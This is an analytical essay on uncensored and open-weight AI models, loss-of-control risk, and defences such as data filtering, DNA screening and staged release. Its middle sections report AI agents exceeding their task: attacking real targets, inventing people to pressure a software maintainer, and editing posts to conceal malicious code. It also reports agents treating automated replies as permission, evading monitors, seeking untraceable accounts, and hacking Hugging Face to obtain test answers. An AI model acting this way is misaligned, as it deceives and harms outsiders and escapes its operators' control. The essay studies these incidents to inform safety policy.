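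ChaosGPT was built with Auto-GPT, which ran on OpenAI models trained to refuse harmful requests, so it wasn't an uncensored model. That training didn't stop it from pursuing the stated goal of destroying humanity, perhaps because each step, such as a web search, looked harmless. ChaosGPT failed because it wasn't capable of doing anything more harmful.

Agents are now far more capable. In late 2026 UK AISI tested several on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. The agents received an objective and no further guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

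The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. They had also run the tests without security staff, switched off one of Windows' protections, and accidentally given the agents too good a starting position, so real organisations would often be harder to attack. But an agent that can work towards a hostile goal for 15 hours without help is a much more serious tool than ChaosGPT was.

Missing refusals matter most directly if someone gives such an agent ChaosGPT's orders. An uncensored model would probably try to follow an explicit instruction to destroy humanity, which a mainstream model today would probably refuse. At first this would be misuse rather than loss of control, because the agent would be doing what its operator wanted and the operator could switch it off. It would become loss of control if the operator wanted to stop the agent and couldn't, for example after telling it to resist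 being shut down.

To keep running after its operator changed their mind, the agent would need computers, money and accounts that the operator couldn't reach. There is a little evidence on whether a model could get these. During a security test in which Anthropic had unknowingly left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the internet, the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment accounts to buy a phone number. That failed, but it found a free email service and used it to open an account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to. These abilities would help an agent stay out of reach, but running on rented servers for months while people search for it would be much harder.

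Open weights would remove one obstacle to loss of control. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights to copy itself outside the developer's control, whereas an agent running on an open-weight model could download them, although it would still need expensive hardware if the model was large.

### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

People who remove refusals usually want to change only that behavior, but training can change a model in ways nobody intended. Betley and colleagues found an example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained models that already had ordinary safety training, using examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws.

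The models learned to write insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper on the same effect, they also began to give toxic and disturbing answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. On a selected set of questions, the altered GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original gave almost none.

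If training on a narrow set of bad programming examples can make a model hostile in general, uncensoring a model by training it on examples in which it helps with crimes might do the same.

Betley and colleagues checked this by training other models to accept harmful requests. Those models showed much less hostility on unrelated questions than the insecure-code models did, even though they agreed to far more harmful requests. The insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests. The journal version, which *Nature* published in January 2026, also distinguishes accepting harmful requests from hostility on unrelated questions, and reports misaligned answers in up to about half of cases with a newer model.

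Two further comparisons suggest why. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. The teaching examples had equally serious flaws, but the assistant wasn't deceiving anyone, whereas in the original examples it was quietly working against the user. Models trained to accept harmful requests learn from examples of an assistant doing what its user wants, so they may learn to obey users rather than betray them. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show that a model reasons about an assistant's motives as a person would.

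The comparison is the best evidence on this question, and it counts against the idea that removing refusals generally makes a model hostile. But it doesn't cover every uncensored model, because makers use different methods and training material. Training a model on extremist propaganda or instructions for fraud may change much more than its willingness to comply. The original experiment also measured mainly models' written answers to questions. A model that writes that AI should rule the world may be no more likely to disobey when given a task, and GPT-4o was a much weaker agent than the models of 2026.

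### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

The clearest evidence about agents that overstep their task came from an accident. In July 2026 UK AISI was running an exercise in which agents had to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The institute had given them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the testing systems.

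According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of an exercise. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

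Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. UK AISI thinks they were trying to complete a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could only succeed by going outside the exercise. But in other runs, agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to succeed as intended. In its account of the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI (2026) notes that the instructions specified which systems were in scope but not what the agents could do with the open internet.

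The institute found no real-world harm, and it shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The agents hadn't broken out of the testing environment or tried to. They were acting against their operators' wishes, but the operators could stop them, so this wasn't loss of control in the full sense. However, the misbehaviour had been going on since 25 July before anyone noticed.

UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its public release and published the results in September. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) also gives the figures for two older models.

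| Test, with the hacking filters off | Model | Runs with unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Live internet, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Live internet, July 2026 | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| Simulation, published September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| Simulation, published September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
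| Simulation, published September 2026 | GPT-5.5 | None |

The percentages from the two tests aren't comparable because the upper half of the table counts any unsanctioned action, while the lower half counts only completed supply-chain attacks.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated targets outside that scope. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which UK AISI considers the main limitation of the result.

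UK AISI's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many serious signs of misbehaviour from Astra as from Sol. Both findings could be right, because writing software differs from being told to hack something. OpenAI also found Astra much harder than Sol to trick into answering dangerous requests. If that is right, the model with stronger refusals overstepped more than four times as often in UK AISI's simulation, which is further evidence that refusing bad requests and staying within a task are separate abilities.

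### Filters or agents

Neither test used an uncensored model in the usual sense. UK AISI had switched off the filters around the models, but there is no sign that anyone had removed the refusals trained into them. The institute had relied on that training, and said it hadn't previously been clear that such models needed to be told not to deceive people online.

The institute didn't run the same exercise with the filters on. The filters are designed to block this kind of attack, but without that comparison, nobody can say how many of the 19 actions they would have prevented, or how much of the behaviour was due to their absence and how much to the agents.

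Differences between models are more informative because the filters were off for all of them in the July exercise. The rate was 9 in 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If their true rates were the same, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't. For instance, the one GPT-5.6 Sol run counted here reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public.

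A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic restarted models from one point in the record of the attack on the software project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models under similar conditions. UK AISI edited the record to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and the rate of attacks didn't fall. The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model often agreed that attacking was harmful and then attacked anyway. Something about Mythos 5 itself must explain much of this behavior.

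Anthropic has come closer to testing the effect of filters. It examined in depth three of four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, and found that the filters it ships with a public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. This is good evidence that missing filters let the harm happen, but weaker evidence about what the agents would have done after being blocked, because the filters were tested on records of what the agents had already done. Mythos 5 had already tried several ways around other obstacles, and might have looked for a way around the filters too.

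Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames both its security arrangements and the model, which it says reasoned in a biased way and was willing to do harm to finish its task. That is a fair reading, but Anthropic also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. The agents pursued the goal they had been given and disregarded limits that their operators had taken for granted. A fully uncensored model that tries to do whatever its user asks could fail in the same way.

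### When an agent stops

Refusal training might still help in these situations, because an agent that notices it is about to hurt someone needs to be willing to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts, realised the systems were real, and abandoned the attack. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

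Stopping a task partway because it would do harm is a lot like refusing a harmful request. If the two depend on the same training, a person who removes a model's refusals to get franker answers may also remove its tendency to stop. An uncensored agent would then be more likely to do serious damage that its operator didn't intend. This seems the most plausible way uncensoring could make loss of control more likely, but the evidence for it is indirect. The research model may also have stopped partly by chance, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

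An experiment could settle much of this question. Researchers would remove the refusals from a copy of a capable open-weight model, then give the original and the copy the same long tasks in a sealed simulation, with outer filters on for half of each model's runs. Comparing the results would show the separate effects of the refusals and the filters.

If the effect is large, the researchers could detect it with a fairly small experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference like that between Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3%, they would need about 43 runs per group, compared with about 435 per group for a rise from 5% to 10%. Even the smaller difference would matter for a model that thousands of people run as an agent on their own machines, where a runaway task may go unnoticed for much longer than three days.

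## Whether defences can make up for missing refusals

The July 2026 letter against restricting open-weight models had 25 signatories on its first day (Lichtenberg, 2026). It had 77 by the time Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by early August.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control a model after releasing it and altered copies are hard to trace. It argues that open weights still strengthen defenders, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that open weights let many teams find and repair software flaws. The signatories include security companies such as CrowdStrike, and Venice, which sells access to uncensored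 models.

In the reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei used biology to explain why he doubted that wide access favours defenders. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

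The two sides mostly have different attacks in mind, and both could be right. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines, but nobody can do that for human bodies. Amodei's timescale is open to some dispute. American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, although making and distributing enough of it took much longer. Some defences also work against any virus. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* recommends better protective equipment, germ-killing lighting and routine genetic monitoring for unknown pathogens. Governments could have these ready before an attack, but they would have to pay for them without knowing whether one will come.

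### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face had to defend itself against an attack less than two weeks before the letter appeared. Over a weekend in July, models that OpenAI was testing got into the site through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems. They were apparently looking for answers to the tests they were taking, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models gained enough control to change the site's private source code.

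According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. Investigators then had to reconstruct the intruders' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log contained many real attack commands, and the developer's filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, ran it on their own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from being sent outside the company.

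The case is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, and The Indian Express reports that other security researchers had made similar complaints. But the investigators only needed a model that would read attack code, not one that refuses nothing. A closed developer could have met most of that need by verifying their identity and lifting the filter for them. Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly shared models, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to prepare for attacks by having a model ready that they can run themselves.

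The case also slightly weakens the claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when Z.ai released it, but CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the best closed models. It could still make sense of what OpenAI's models had done. But reading a log is easier than carrying out an attack, and stopping an intruder who is still moving through the network would be a harder test.

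Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers and the hardware to run GLM-5.2. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a model that runs on cheaper machines would be good enough for a smaller victim. For a school or a hospital, that question matters more than whether GLM-5.2 is free to download.

### How much warning closed models give

Because open-weight models trail closed ones, defenders usually have some months to prepare before anyone can download a model with a new dangerous ability.

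Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined many kinds of tests and estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, the UK AI Security Institute published a separate estimate for hacking. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a Claude model from four months earlier, and matched one from seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

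A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train for those tests. The longer lag on long attacks is mildly reassuring, since a large attack would need many steps.

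The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports, based on the institute's findings, that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare. Even a few months can matter. Suppose someone uses a closed model to find a kind of software flaw, and every two months half of the organisations still exposed repair it.

| Months before an equivalent open-weight model appears | Organisations still exposed |
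|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 4 | 25% |

In practice the slowest organisations may include the ones where an attack would do most damage. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, malware called WannaCry exploited the flaw and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya used the same flaw in late June, more than three months after the fix. (It also spread with stolen passwords, so the fix alone would not have stopped it.)

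Four months is therefore enough time to write a fix and for well-run companies to install it, but it may not be enough for everyone else. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the risk-management organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's point applies to organisations that use the same software and accept updates automatically, while Papadatos's applies to old medical equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports or that a hospital can't switch off for an afternoon.

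Patching protects against attacks that exploit software flaws, including flaws that a future uncensored model could find, provided defenders find them first. Developers can make that more likely by giving defenders early access to their best closed models. Patching doesn't stop attacks that begin with a weak password or an employee opening a malicious attachment, as many ordinary attacks do.

With four to seven months' warning, a government could buy masks or tighten rules on laboratory supplies, but it could not develop, test and distribute a vaccine. It also wouldn't know which virus to prepare for. The warning therefore helps much less against a pandemic than against a hacking campaign.

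### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of a model's training text, so removing the model's refusals doesn't give it that knowledge. An alternative is "unlearning", in which the developer trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that people can reverse unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples, which suggests that the knowledge remains in the weights in some form.

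*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Some were trained on ordinary data, and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The researchers used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small AI model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

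The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of two thousand books. This was more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods that developers apply after the main training.

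That is far better than refusal training, which a hobbyist with a laptop can undo. A lone novice would struggle to collect so much specialist text and might not recognise the right material. A state laboratory could collect it more easily but would need the model less.

O'Brien and colleagues found a serious weakness in filtering. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information that was supplied to them, for example through a search tool. If most of the relevant information is already online, as people who expect little danger from uncensored models argue, an agent with a web browser can look up much of what the developer left out. Filtering would then work best against knowledge that is hard to find or scattered across many papers.

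The experiment also used small models and written questions. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, or learn it from fewer examples. The results therefore don't show how well the same method would protect a frontier model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried something similar for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company said it had removed hacking-related material while keeping general programming skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version that kept the material, according to The Indian Express. No outside organisation had verified the figures.

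The reduction is real, if the figures are right, but small. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker who could try each task twice, with independent attempts, would succeed about 96% of the time with the filtered model. (Real attempts at the same task are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.)

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports more of Moonshot's results in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, its article on the November release of the weights.

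| Model | Moonshot's own test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 85.7% | Not given |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not given | 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 100% |

The ExploitBench score is the most worrying number in the table. British and American government testers had measured the original Kimi K3 at only 32.2% in July, and the best American models at 76.2%. Moonshot may have run the test differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. If they are taken at face value, an open-weight model with deliberately reduced hacking ability came close in November to the best closed models' scores from July. DeepSeek's model also scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. One company's restraint achieves little if hackers can use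 a competitor's model instead.

Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot removed the material late. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of the existing K3. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from two later stages, a middle stage of training and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking before then.

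Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to handle a biological virus, but finding flaws in programs takes many of the same skills as writing programs. Developers don't want to give those skills up, because customers pay for them. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of this conflict between safety and usefulness.

Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company could meet that aim and still release a model as good at hacking as the best closed model. The aim also becomes easier to meet each time a competitor releases a stronger model.

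### Screening DNA orders

Other defences don't depend on what information a model contains. Someone who wants to build a virus from a genetic sequence normally has to obtain DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do both.

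Screening DNA orders is aimed at the person Amodei worries about most, a novice who has gained skills from a model but has no laboratory or employer to make an order look legitimate. It would also make it harder to obtain the DNA, a step that Hong and colleagues left out of their laboratory trial by supplying the materials. If a model triples a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work, screening that stops two thirds of the novices who would otherwise have obtained the DNA cancels out the increase. If it stops only a third, the overall chance of success is still double what it would be with neither the model nor screening.

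That calculation assumes that screening stops skilled and unskilled laboratory workers equally often. But the novices who learn most from a model may also be the best at getting past a supplier's checks, perhaps with the model's help. If so, screening would have to stop more than two thirds.

Current screening of DNA orders has large gaps. In a test that Esvelt and two colleagues described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were harmless by themselves, but the researchers had tried to evade the checks, as a terrorist would. Screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less, which is a good reason to require it by law everywhere. Some laboratories also own machines that make DNA, and these need built-in screening because checks on commercial orders don't cover them.

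Even perfect screening of DNA orders would not stop a government laboratory that makes its own DNA, or someone who steals a pathogen. It also has no effect on cyberattacks. But it is one of the few defences that work equally well whether the attacker used a closed model, an uncensored one or a textbook, and governments can improve it without predicting how capable the next open-weight model will be.

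### Police and hosting sites

Police look for signs that someone intends an attack, rather than for the ability to carry one out. They can catch people who buy suspicious materials, recruit accomplices or talk about their plans, and a model can't prevent these mistakes unless the user asks it for advice. This makes policing most useful against groups and against attacks that take a long time to prepare, including biological ones.

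Law enforcement is weakest against a person who works alone and tells no one. If that person uses an uncensored model on a private computer, police also lose a possible source of warnings, because a closed model's developer might have reported the person's questions. The threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, as both of the 2025 bombers did. Police may also know the names of hackers who work for a foreign government but be unable to arrest them.

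Deleting uncensored models from hosting sites does little to stop determined users, because the 10a Labs census found so many copies. It can still reduce some of the harm from image generators, because much of that harm comes from people who wouldn't go to much trouble to find a copy elsewhere.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. IT之家 estimates that even a heavily compressed copy would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can handle, so most people who want to use it will have to rent computers or pay a service that runs it. Those companies could check customers' identities and watch for abuse, although one service, Abliteration, keeps no records by default. Requiring both of every company that rents out large models would therefore do more against catastrophic misuse than deleting thousands of small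 models. A criminal group or a state could still buy its own machines, and hardware is getting cheaper.

### A release nobody can undo

A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't undo the mistake. If it holds back a safe model for three months, it loses three months of sales and its users lose three months of benefits, but it can still release the model afterwards. This difference is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before release. Amodei and the companies that signed the letter agree that publishing weights is irreversible, even though they disagree about what to do.

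It is a weaker reason to delay indefinitely. If another company is about to release an equally capable model, one developer's delay may give the world only a few extra weeks. Waiting also has disadvantages for defenders, as Hugging Face's investigators would point out.

The danger from a released model also changes over time. Software improves, so a model that could break into many networks in 2026 may be able to break into far fewer in 2030, unless someone has trained it further or given it better tools. Human immune systems don't improve that quickly, so a model that could help someone start a pandemic in 2026 would be about as dangerous in 2030, unless governments had by then put in place the screening, monitoring and protective equipment to limit the harm.

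Developers can get some of the benefits of both closed and open release by offering a new model as a closed service before publishing its weights. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available to customers on 24 October and released the weights on 5 November. Outside testers could have examined the model during those twelve days, and Moonshot could have withheld the weights if they had found something alarming. Twelve days is long enough to run automated hacking tests, but the laboratory trial that measured how much models help novices took eight weeks.
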